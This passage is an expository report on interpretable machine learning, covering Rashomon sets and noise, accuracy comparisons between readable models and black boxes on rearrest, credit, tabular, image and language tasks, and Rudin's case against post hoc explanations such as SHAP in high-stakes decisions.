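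Noisy outcomes enlarge the Rashomon set, the set of models that are about equally accurate. A large set is likely to contain a simple model, so choosing a simple model often sacrifices no accuracy. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) connected the size of the set to simplicity, and *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) connected noise to the size of the set. Rudin and colleagues used both findings to argue that many high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models by default.

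### How noise makes the set large

Outcomes are noisy when the features do not settle them, so that borrowers with identical records turn out differently. Suppose a group with identical features makes up a share *s* of applicants and defaults with probability *p*. Switching a model from the better prediction for this group to the worse one raises its error rate by

*s* × |1 − 2*p*|.

Suppose a model switches its prediction for 10% of applicants from default to repayment. If 95% of them default, accuracy falls by nine percentage points. If 55% default, it falls by one point, and if half default, it doesn't change. When outcomes are noisier, a model can therefore change more of its predictions and stay within the accuracy tolerance.

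Semenova, Chen and colleagues describe a longer path from noise to simple models, which includes the choices of the person fitting them:

1. Noise makes the loss more variable. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of people, and someone then reverses 20% of the labels at random. Its measured error rate rises to 26%, and the variance of the loss rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. With more variance, performance on the training data is a worse guide to performance on new people.
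3. The analyst sees this in cross-validation and switches to a simpler kind of model, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are nearly as good as the best one.

That share is the Rashomon ratio:

Rashomon ratio = number of models in R(ε) / number of models in F.

In all 19 data sets the researchers examined, the ratio fell as models became more complex. Allowing trees to have another level adds many more bad trees than good ones. The researchers also reversed up to 25% of the labels in 12 data sets and found that the number of near-best trees rose on average.

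Semenova, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and these measures rests mostly on experiments. A simpler model is also not necessarily readable. In their tests, cross-validation chose fewer boosted trees as noise increased, but a lender that cut its model from 1,000 boosted trees to 300 would still have a black box.

### From a large set to a simple model

The easiest case to analyse is one where the simple models are scattered at random among the complex ones. If there are *m* simple models and the Rashomon ratio is *r*, the chance that at least one simple model is in the Rashomon set is about

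1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*.

With a ratio of 1%, 459 randomly scattered simple models give a 99% chance that at least one of them is good. But the ratios that Semenova, Rudin and Parr called large, for trees with seven levels of questions, were only about 10⁻³⁹. At that ratio, reaching 99% would take almost 5 × 10³⁹ simple models. If simple models do turn up among the good ones, it is because they are much better than random members of the class.

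Semenova, Rudin and Parr call random scattering artificial, and their main theorem replaces it with two conditions. The loss must be smooth, meaning that a small change in a model's predictions changes its loss only slightly, and every good complex model must have a simple model within some distance δ. If the Rashomon set has room for several good models more than 2δ apart, with space around each, then each has a simple neighbour that none of the others can share. The set therefore contains at least that many simple models.

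The argument depends mostly on the closeness condition. If a simple model's predictions differ from the best model's for only 2% of people, its error rate is at most two percentage points higher, whether the Rashomon set is large or small. A large set mainly increases the number of simple models to choose from.

Rudin and colleagues defend the condition by noting that trees can approximate any function and that a single deeper tree can reproduce any set of boosted trees. But that tree may be far too large to read, so this does not show that a readable model is close.

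Semenova, Rudin and Parr say most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, and they suggest an indirect sign. Across 38 data sets, five algorithms performed similarly whenever the ratio was large. A lender that gets similar results from several algorithms therefore has some reason to look for a simple model. But results counted as similar if they were within about five percentage points, which may be a bigger difference than a lender can tolerate. The algorithms also sometimes performed similarly when the ratio was small.

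### Eight groups of borrowers

This example shows what the size of the set of good models can and cannot guarantee. Suppose a lender serves seasonal workers and knows three things about each: whether they earn in summer or winter, whether their repayments are due in summer or winter, and whether they have ever paid late. This gives eight groups, which we assume are the same size. In three of them, each borrower's two possible outcomes are equally likely.

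| Earns in summer | Repays in summer | Has paid late | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | repays | repays |
| no | no | yes | coin flip | coin flip |
| no | yes | no | coin flip | coin flip |
| no | yes | yes | defaults | defaults |
| yes | no | no | repays | **defaults** |
| yes | no | yes | defaults | defaults |
| yes | yes | no | repays | repays |
| yes | yes | yes | coin flip | coin flip |

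*Invented data; bold marks the only difference between the cases.*

A rule assigns "lend" or "refuse" to each group, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The best ones are right about all five clear groups and wrong about half the people in the three coin-flip groups, an error rate of 18.75%. Since either prediction is equally good for a coin-flip group, 2³ = 8 rules tie for best. With a tolerance of zero, the Rashomon ratio is 8/256, or about 3%, in both cases.

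In case A, the people in the clear groups who default are those who have paid late, so the rule "refuse anyone who has paid late" is among the eight. In case B, people default when they earn in one season and have to repay in the other, so no one-feature rule is among the eight. The best one-feature rule has an error rate of 31.25%.

Moving the coin flips to other groups would not help in case B. Any rule that uses one feature or none matches the pattern of mismatched seasons in exactly four of the eight groups, so it must be wrong about at least one of the five clear groups. A large Rashomon set therefore need not contain a model of a given simplicity.

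Noise does improve the odds. The five clear groups could have 2⁵ = 32 different patterns of outcomes, and rules with at most one feature can match eight of them, or 25%. If all eight groups were clear, such rules could match only eight of 256 patterns, or about 3%. These odds treat every pattern as equally likely. Real borrowers' risk often rises steadily with debts or late payments, which favours simple rules, but this steady rise does not follow from the size of the set.

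Case B also has a readable solution, because "refuse if the seasons differ" is one of the eight tied rules. The lender loses accuracy only if it insists on a rule that uses a single feature. Whether there is a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity can therefore depend on how simple the model has to be.

### How to count models

The Rashomon ratio also depends on how people count models. Suppose the lender adds a fourth feature unrelated to repayment, such as whether the borrower was born in an even month. The eight groups become 16, six of them with random outcomes. Now 64 of the 65,536 possible rules tie, so the ratio falls from 3% to 0.1%, although nothing about the borrowers has changed.

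For infinite classes, *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) defines the ratio using a probability distribution over the models, which someone has to choose. Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that highly correlated features make the ratio artificially small. They propose counting distinct sets of predictions instead of models, which removes duplicates but would not solve the irrelevant-feature problem.

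A high ratio can mean that every model in the class is bad. If case B had no coin flips, every rule with at most one feature would misclassify half the borrowers. All eight such rules would tie, so the ratio within that class would be 100%. An analyst could discover the problem by using cross-validation to compare this class with a richer one, but not from the ratio alone.

### What a restriction costs

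Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a restriction on the class of models and split a fitted model's error into two parts:

error = error of the best model in the class + extra error from fitting to limited data.

Restricting the class of models can never reduce the error of the best model in the class, but it can reduce the error that fitting adds. Suppose the best readable model has an error rate of 21% and the best black box 19%. With 500 records, fitting might add one percentage point to the readable model's error and five to the black box's, so the readable model would have the lower error rate, 22% compared with 24%. If the added error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, 50,000 records would cut it to 0.1 and 0.5 points. The black box would then have the lower error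 rate, 19.5% compared with 21.1%.

Almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability is therefore possible, as Dziugaite and colleagues conclude. For example, a readable model may be more accurate than a less readable one for a small lender, but less accurate for a large bank with the same kind of customers.

Rudin applies the argument to most tables of data with noisy outcomes. She excludes tasks such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where the image determines the answer and complex neural networks dominate. Rudin and colleagues add that the Rashomon set can be tiny if a complicated function determines the labels without noise. A black box's predictions are such labels, so a simple model trained to imitate them may do so badly, even when another simple model fitted to the real outcomes is as accurate as the black box.

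Interpretable models can still perform worse than complex ones when the data are noisy. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of donor kidneys, a system that used interpretable rules for 93.5% of the organs had an average decision cost 9.1% higher than that of boosted trees.

### Finding the simple model

Even if an accurate simple model exists, the lender may be unable to find it. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule that accepts anyone who meets every condition on at least one of three lists. Unless a widely doubted conjecture in computer science is true, no fast method can always learn such a rule in this form. A fast method can learn it as a single list of either-or conditions, which can express every rule the three lists can but may be far too long to read.

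The best reply is that researchers can now search some classes of simple models completely. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, a program that lists every near-best small tree. Ten yes-or-no features and four levels of questions allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees, so TreeFARMS cannot check them one by one.

TreeFARMS scores each tree by its error rate plus a penalty for every leaf, or end point. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct at least 1% of predictions to be worthwhile. Like Marx and colleagues' solver, the program rules out many candidates at once. If even the best score an unfinished tree could reach is outside the tolerance, the program discards every tree that could grow from it.

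In one test, TreeFARMS found about 100 million near-best trees in 46 seconds, while a method that samples trees at random found 488 distinct trees, most of them not good enough to count as near-best. Rudin and colleagues report that CART, the standard tree-fitting method that Breiman helped invent, rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set. CART picks one question at a time and never optimises the tree as a whole. Rudin argues that when Breiman gave trees a B for prediction, he was grading CART and not every possible tree.

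Exact searches are still slow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that fitting even one optimised tree can take up to 100 times as long as fitting an ordinary one. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) reduces the computing time by listing trees from best to worst, so that a user can stop at any point. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) instead estimates the set of good trees, in time that grows with the number of trees in it.

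TreeFARMS also requires yes-or-no features, so someone has to turn income into questions such as "below $30,000?" before the search starts. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) removed this limit in *ArborEnum* with the first exact method for numerical features such as income. They found that a search using coarse cut-offs can miss many good trees.

A complete list of near-best trees does not show how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model, because each tree is compared only with the best small tree. Rudin and colleagues therefore advise fitting black boxes first to see how accurate a model can be, and then trying to match that accuracy with an interpretable model.

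## How interpretable models compare in accuracy

In published comparisons, the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model is usually too small to detect when predicting rearrest, modest for most tabular data, and large for language models.

### Predicting rearrest

The best-known comparison is between COMPAS and a rule list of four lines. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced CORELS, a program that looks for the rule list with the lowest training error plus a penalty for each rule. Like TreeFARMS, it searches completely, so it can prove that no better list exists among those it was allowed to build. From ProPublica's records, it produced this rule for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

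1. If the person is 18–20 years old and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

In tenfold cross-validation, rule lists like this one correctly predicted whether a person would be rearrested for 66.5% of the people held back for testing. COMPAS was right for 66.0%, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest. Each figure had a standard deviation of almost two points across the ten tests, so the half-point difference isn't meaningful. Both methods wrongly predicted rearrest more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

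The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence for interpretable models than it may seem. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that COMPAS is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it, and its documentation suggests that people could follow it if they could see it. The rule lists also had an advantage because CORELS fitted them to other defendants from the same county.

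Angelino and colleagues found that eight other methods, including random forests and boosting, did not differ significantly in accuracy from their rule lists. But they ran most of these methods with default settings and gave them the same yes-or-no features as the rule lists, such as "aged 21–22", so the black boxes could not use exact ages. A well-tuned black box with the full records might have done slightly better. Marx and colleagues' linear classifier used 18 features and was only 66.6% accurate on a balanced version of the records, so there is little sign that the gain would have been large.

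The rule lists also varied with the data used to fit them. In about three of the ten tests, the list had an extra rule predicting arrest for people aged 23–25 with two or three prior offences. The prediction for a 24-year-old with two prior offences therefore depended on which tenth of the records the researchers held back.

The same study found no clear tie in predicting whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they searched. Logistic regression and two black-box methods correctly predicted more of the weapons than the rule lists did, but they also raised more false alarms. The better model depends on how the police weigh a missed weapon against a needless search.

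### The 2018 FICO challenge

In 2018, FICO released about 10,000 anonymised applications for credit secured on a home and challenged researchers to build an explainable model of default. Each record had 23 features and a label showing whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

One team decided to build a model that people could read instead of explaining a black box. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe the result, which works in three steps:

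1. Cut each feature into intervals and give points for each interval.
2. Sort the features into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history, and turn each group's points into its own estimate of the risk of default.
3. Combine the ten estimates in a weighted sum and turn the total into a final risk.

If *r*ₖ is the estimate from group *k*, then

*r*ₖ = σ(*b*ₖ + points in group *k*)

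final risk = σ(*b* + Σₖ αₖ*r*ₖ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The weights αₖ and the constants *b* and *b*ₖ come from the data. One feature is an external credit rating, where a low rating means high risk. A borrower rated 33 is below the cut-offs at 64, 71, 76 and 81 and gets points for each: 0.782, 0.748, 0.595 and 0.768. Everyone with a rating loses 1.094 points, which leaves this borrower with 1.799. Because points for falling below a cut-off are never negative, a worse rating can never lower the estimated risk.

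Chen and colleagues compared this model with others in tenfold cross-validation. They gave the other models either the original features or the same intervals.

| Model | Accuracy, original features | Accuracy, intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model (interpretable) | – | 73.8% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Two-layer neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% |
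| Single decision tree (CART) | 70.2% | 71.2% |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% |

*The neural network is the version with sigmoid units.*

The fair comparison is in the last column, where the top four models are within a point of each other. The interpretable model leads XGBoost on the original features by 2.9 points, but most of that lead came from preparing the data. Boosted trees can find useful cut-offs themselves, so XGBoost's large improvement with intervals suggests that the researchers had not tuned it well. The result is good evidence that the interpretable model loses little accuracy here, but not that it is more accurate.

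A much simpler model won first place. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), it had two rules with three conditions each and an accuracy of 72%, compared with about 74% for the best model. The judges showed data scientists an explanation of each model, asked them to predict its output, and scored the entry on how accurately and quickly they did so, so first place rewarded being easy to follow. A lender that decided 10,000 such applications a year would make about 200 more mistakes with the two rules than with the best model. The rules also sort applicants into only two groups, which is too coarse for a lender that sets interest rates by risk.

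The challenge suited interpretable models. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team's original entry, notes that each of the 23 features was already meaningful on its own. The applicants' outcomes also seem to have been unusually hard to predict, since about half of the applicants defaulted and no model classified even three quarters of them correctly.

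### Tables of data in general

Two well-known data sets cannot show how often readable models match black boxes. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 data sets from earlier research to build a better test, and kept only 51. They removed duplicates, artificial data, pictures stored as tables and anything with fewer than 500 training cases. Many of the tiny data sets seemed to come from textbooks and tutorials, and only four of the 142 they could date were published after 2010.

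Small data sets make simple models look more competitive than they are, because complex models have too little data to learn from and small differences in accuracy are hard to detect. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), for example, calls a readable method competitive with XGBoost based on a few widely used data sets, including one on heart disease.

That method is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It uses boosting to learn a separate curve for each feature, and sometimes a surface for a pair of features. The prediction is the sum of their heights, so a person can see how much each feature adds. EBMs are also in TabArena, which ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. A method rated 400 points above another should beat it ten times for every loss.

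*TabAbax* (2026), a report on a new model for tabular data, gives the ranking of 99 methods as of October 2026. The table shows some of these methods.

| Method | Type | Elo | Avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | pretrained network | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 | pretrained network | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | pretrained network | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
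| XGBoost | boosted trees | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM | readable curves | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost, default settings | boosted trees | 1,209 | 20.8% |
| APLR | readable bent lines | 1,185 | 22.3% |
| Linear model | weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% |

*Avoidable error is the share of a method's error that would disappear, on average, if the user switched to the best method for each data set. The pretrained networks use default settings. The other methods are tuned and combine several settings, except where marked.*

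At these ratings, LightGBM should beat an EBM about 71% of the time, but usually not by much. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that switching from an EBM to LightGBM would reduce the error by about 4%. For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena measures error as one minus the AUC, so if an EBM had an AUC of 0.80, LightGBM's would be about 0.81. The same calculation gives a larger reduction for predicting quantities, such as house prices (6.5%), than for predicting categories (3.4%).

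The ranking also shows how a weak baseline can reverse a result. The tuned EBM ranks above XGBoost with default settings but below tuned XGBoost, so a researcher who tuned only the EBM could truthfully report that it ranked higher.

A person who needs a readable model may lose more accuracy than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, the best EBM entry combines several EBMs, each of which averages models fitted to different parts of the training data. A single set of curves might be slightly less accurate. Second, the 99 methods include no scoring tables or optimised small trees, which are simpler than EBMs. The most similar method among the 99 is the linear model, which did much worse. But linear models can improve a lot when their inputs are divided into well-chosen intervals, as logistic regression did on the FICO data, so this result probably understates how accurate a good scoring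 table can be.

Rudin objects to judging methods on fixed data sets because in practice analysts look at a model's results, correct the data and refit the model. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data. Reading the models produced larger gains because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been generated. Rankings based on fixed data can't measure this advantage, but the evidence for it comes from one project, and an analyst could also use a readable model to clean the data and then deploy a black box.

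### Whether pretrained models have reopened a gap

Until recently, boosted trees were the most accurate black-box models for tabular data. Pretrained networks such as Prior Labs' TabPFN now lead. Developers train such a network once on a huge number of tables, which are largely artificial in TabPFN's case. A lender then gives the network its past loans and a new application, and the network predicts the outcome without the lender fitting a model. The first version of TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows, while TabPFN-3.5, released in September 2026, can handle a million. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million weights, too many for anyone to follow its calculation.

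These networks have reopened an accuracy gap with interpretable models. By the same rough calculation as before, switching from an EBM to TabPFN-3.5 would reduce the error by about 14%, more than three times the reduction from switching to LightGBM. An AUC of 0.80 would become about 0.83, so the model would rank about three more pairs in every 100 correctly. LimiX-2 would reduce the error by about 18%. *TabAbax* presents a competing product but ranks TabPFN-3.5 well above it, so the evidence for TabPFN-3.5 does not come only from its developers.

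The lead is less secure under realistic conditions. TabArena splits its data at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases, whereas a lender's future applicants may differ from its past ones. *Beyond IID* (2026), some of whose authors work for Prior Labs, tested earlier pretrained networks on later periods and on new groups, such as patients from another hospital. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), even the best of them fell behind well-tuned conventional models on these tests. TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed the gap, and it matches the best conventional models on tables of up to 100,000 rows. On the full set, which includes larger tables, ordinary neural networks tuned for each task are still ahead.

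The average gain is also a poor guide to any one task. Pretraining cannot make an outcome predictable if the features leave it largely undetermined. TabArena includes the FICO records, but an average over 51 data sets cannot show whether pretrained networks outperform the models that tied on those records. A lender that tested its scoring table against boosted trees in 2024 should therefore repeat the test with a pretrained network, using loans made after those used to fit the models.

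### Images

A loan record has features that mean something, but a single pixel does not. A readable model for images therefore has to build its own meaningful features, and researchers have tried two main ways of doing this. A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and bases its prediction on the similarities. A concept bottleneck network first estimates things that people have names for and then uses only those estimates:

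image → concepts → prediction.

For example, a network that reads chest X-rays might first estimate whether there is fluid around the lungs and whether the heart is enlarged. If it then computes the diagnosis as a weighted sum of these findings, a doctor can see how much each one contributed. Training such a network requires images that people have labelled with both the findings and the diagnosis.

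Rudin argues that some forms of interpretability don't reduce accuracy, even in computer vision. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that concept bottleneck models typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks. Both claims can be true, because adding a readable last step may leave accuracy unchanged, while a network that can use only named concepts loses any useful information those concepts leave out. In both designs, an ordinary deep network still computes the similarities or concepts, so people can read only the end of the calculation.

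### Language models with readable parts

The survey makes the same claim about language models built to be readable, including those whose developers force most of the weights to zero. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) groups such attempts under five design principles, including aligning parts of the model with human concepts. The largest test of this idea described in this report is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs.

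In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) used an automatic system to label more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with about 33,000 concepts. They placed a concept layer between the main network and the output. The score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from at most 32 named concepts, at most 128 unnamed features that the model learned, and a remainder. A user can see which concepts raised a token's score and can strengthen or weaken those concepts.

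To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, the researchers trained small models with and without it on the same data, using four different amounts of computation. In both types of language model they tested, the layer reduced performance slightly, and the gap did not grow with scale. The fitted curves even suggest that models with the layer improve faster, but Madsen and colleagues warn against relying on this, because the fixed list of concepts takes up too much of the smallest models and makes them look unusually bad. The experiment supports the claim that the gap stays small over the range tested, but not that models with the layer will overtake the others.

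The full-size model, Steerling-8B, averaged 51.6% across seven standard tests. Six open models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%, with an average of 57.8%. Madsen and colleagues emphasise that those models had used two to 16 times as much computation, so the six-point shortfall is not due to interpretability alone. Some of it also came from an unrelated training choice that damaged the model's general knowledge, and the damage was only partly repaired later. The shortfall was much larger on some tests. Steerling-8B solved 8% of the problems on a hard mathematics test, compared with 31% for the best of the six. All six are small, older models, far behind the leading models of late 2026.

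Steerling-8B is also not interpretable in the way a scoring table is. Most of the features used to predict a word may have no name, and billions of weights that nobody can follow determine which concepts are active. The results therefore show that a language model can have one readable layer with little loss of accuracy, but nobody has built a capable language model whose whole calculation a person can read.

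### Where the trade-off is absent, small or large

For rearrest and for credit records like FICO's, these comparisons found no trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. Both tasks have noisy outcomes and a few meaningful features, conditions that also in theory make ties more likely. But even with 10,000 records, a test of two models that disagree about 10% of people can miss a difference in accuracy of about 0.6 percentage points. That difference would mean 60 more mistakes a year for a lender with 10,000 applications and 6,000 more for a bank with a million.

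For most other tables, a readable EBM is only slightly less accurate than boosted trees. The accuracy gap is larger if the alternative is a pretrained network, if the task is to predict a quantity, or if the readable model has to be a plain weighted sum. A deployer can often narrow the gap by choosing better intervals or allowing curves instead of straight lines, though each step makes the model a little harder to read.

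For images and text, interpretable models are much less accurate if people must be able to follow the whole calculation, but may be only slightly less accurate if just the last step has to be readable. A hospital that wants to know which findings led to a diagnosis could accept a model with only a readable last step, but a court that has to check every step of a risk score could not.

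## Interpretable models against explained black boxes in high-stakes decisions

A court that has to check every step of a risk score could use an interpretable model. It could also keep a black box and attach a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the prediction. Rudin argues for the interpretable model in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which appeared in a journal in 2019. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

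1. Post hoc explanations do not reliably describe what the model computes.
2. High-stakes decisions need reasons that people can check and contest.
3. An interpretable model with about the same accuracy is usually available.
4. Deployers should therefore use the interpretable model.

The accuracy comparisons support the third premise for some tasks, such as predicting rearrest, but not for all. Most of the dispute is about the first two premises and what to do when the black box is more accurate.

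### Whether an explanation describes the model

Rudin mainly means explanations that imitate the model. Suppose a lender fits a small tree to copy a black box's decisions. If the copy were perfect, the lender could use the tree instead of the black box. If the tree matches only 90% of the decisions, it misdescribes the other 10%, though the lender can identify those by comparing the two outputs for each applicant.

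A copy that reaches the right prediction from the wrong features is harder to detect. Age and criminal record correlate with race in the American data, so a copy could use race to reproduce a risk score even if the original never uses it. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

Narrower explanations can be exactly true of a black box. A lender can rerun its model with $1,000 less debt and truthfully tell the applicant that she would have qualified. Rudin replies that which change is smallest depends on the applicant, since one may find it easy to pay off $1,000 and another may not. The lender's statement is still true, but it covers only one of the ways the applicant could have qualified.

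Many explanations instead rank the features that mattered most. A common method, SHAP, uses Shapley values from game theory. It starts from a reference applicant, switches the features to the real applicant's values one at a time, and averages each feature's effect on the score over every possible order. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to a risk score, but only when they occur together. SHAP credits the whole 4 to whichever feature it switches second, so each gets 2 on average.

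| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in the score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |

A refusal notice with room for two reasons would name missed payments and recent inquiries. But if the record of credit use was wrong, correcting it would help the applicant more than correcting either of those, and she wouldn't know from the notice to check it. Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would help can also leave out factors that led to the refusal. If the lender refuses anyone with either late payments or high debts, and an applicant has both, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would count as a reason.

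Tests of faithfulness can conflict, as the same applicant's case shows. Suppose her explanation lists only late payments. One test neutralises all the other features, and the explanation passes because the model's output is still a refusal. Another test neutralises late payments instead, and the explanation fails because the output is again a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of three common tests can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that a deployer has to justify its choice of test by the purpose of the explanation.

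### Explanation multiplicity

Explanation multiplicity means that one prediction can have several conflicting explanations. These may come from competing models, different explanation methods, or repeated runs of the same method.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 data sets, and compared their SHAP rankings of the features on cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models was below 0.5. Among defendants in the COMPAS data whom both the boosted trees and the logistic regression rated high-risk, the top-ranked feature was prior convictions for the boosted trees and age for the logistic regression.

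The logistic regression was on average 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the best trees, so not all of these were competing models in the strict sense. The tree-based models were within one percentage point of one another in accuracy. Their explanations had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 between trees and logistic regression, so the headline figure probably overstates how much explanations disagree when models are almost equally accurate. But Apicella and colleagues also found that neural networks differing only in training randomness can reach the same prediction from different features.

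A deployer can't rule out conflicting explanations by checking that its models make the same decisions. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) cites work by Brunet and colleagues showing that predictive multiplicity is not a reliable sign of such conflicts.

Two models can use different features, so a conflict between their explanations does not show that either explanation is false. Conflicts between explanations of a single model are better evidence for Rudin's first premise. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews in which 21 of 25 data scientists said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. In 86% of responses to a separate survey of 24 data scientists, respondents either resolved such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as using a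 favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

Even a single method, SHAP, can explain the same decision differently from one run to the next, because it often estimates its values from a random sample of reference cases. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe a loan applicant whom the same model refused with high confidence each time. One run attributed the refusal to the size of the loan, her existing credit and the length of the loan. Another attributed it to her savings, current account and credit history.

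How often the leading reason changes between runs varies greatly. For a neural network fitted to one large credit data set, it differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs, or 32.0% with a better sampling method. On two smaller data sets, the usual leading reason stayed first in about 96–97% of runs. A lender using boosted trees can avoid the problem, since a version of SHAP for trees produces the same result every time.

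Even an exactly calculated explanation depends on which applicant is used as the reference. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that Shapley values account fully for the difference between two applicants' scores but cannot show that the right applicants were compared. This is true even of an interpretable model. Suppose a score gives two points for each late payment and one for every $10,000 of debt, and the lender refuses someone with two late payments and $40,000 of debt.

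| Reference applicant | Points due to late payments | Points due to debts | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely approved: one late payment, $15,000 of debt | 2 | 2.5 | debts |
| Very strong: no late payments, $10,000 of debt | 4 | 3 | late payments |

The refused applicant can read the whole score and see what either change would do, which she could not do with a black box. But neither she nor the lender can identify a single "main reason" from the score. Competing interpretable models can also lead to refusal for different reasons, so an interpretable model guarantees a true account only of its own calculation, not of the models the lender rejected.

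### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The best-known support for Rudin's second premise comes from medicine. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A rule-learning program found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying, even though doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

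Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. A model trained on these records would correctly predict that patients with asthma had a low risk of death under the existing policy. If a hospital then used the model to decide whom to send home, the hospital would withhold the treatment that had made their risk low.

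The researchers decided not to use the most accurate model, a neural network, on patients. They could have corrected the asthma pattern, but they feared that the network had learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a forerunner of the EBM that was about as accurate as a random forest. The asthma pattern was visible in this model, along with similar ones for chronic lung disease and heart disease. A doctor could remove or redraw the asthma curve without changing the curves for other features.

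The case shows why test accuracy is not enough, since the asthma pattern made the model more accurate on held-out records. It is weaker evidence against explained black boxes, because a post hoc method might also have revealed the pattern. Rudin accepts that an explanation would have exposed a similar fault in an X-ray network, which had learned to recognise the word "portable" on images from mobile machines. Even with a readable model, doctors had to recognise the pattern as dangerous, and they might miss one that contradicts nothing they know.

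Rudin gives two other reasons for wanting a calculation that people can check. A judge may need to combine a score with facts outside it. COMPAS does not take account of how serious the current charge is, and a judge who cannot see the calculation may not know this. People also make mistakes when they enter data. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers, and if 1% are wrong, the chance that a form contains at least one error is

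1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%.

For a rule list that uses only age, sex and prior offences, the figure is 3%. This is an argument for using fewer features, and both readable models and black boxes can have few or many. But a defendant who can recalculate the score is more likely to notice that an error changed it.

### Treatments that work before anyone knows why

The philosopher Alex John London (2019) rejects the second premise for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories about the causes of disease have often led doctors to harmful treatments. London concludes that the first question in medicine should be whether careful testing has shown that a system is accurate and reliable for a particular use.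 Insisting on an interpretable model when the black box is more accurate could lead to more deaths.

Drug trials compare outcomes in patients who take the drug with outcomes in similar patients who don't. Testing a model on old records makes no such comparison, and the pneumonia model would have passed that kind of test. London's comparison therefore supports a black box that has improved patients' outcomes in a trial, but gives little support to one that has only predicted past outcomes well. It also gives no reason to prefer a black box over an equally accurate interpretable model.

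The comparison works less well outside medicine. Patients can usually refuse a drug, and they and their doctors both want them to get better. A defendant can't refuse a risk score, and may want to argue that it is wrong about him. Even if an experiment showed that using the score reduced crime on average, he would still need to know which factors raised his score.

### Whether people use what they can read

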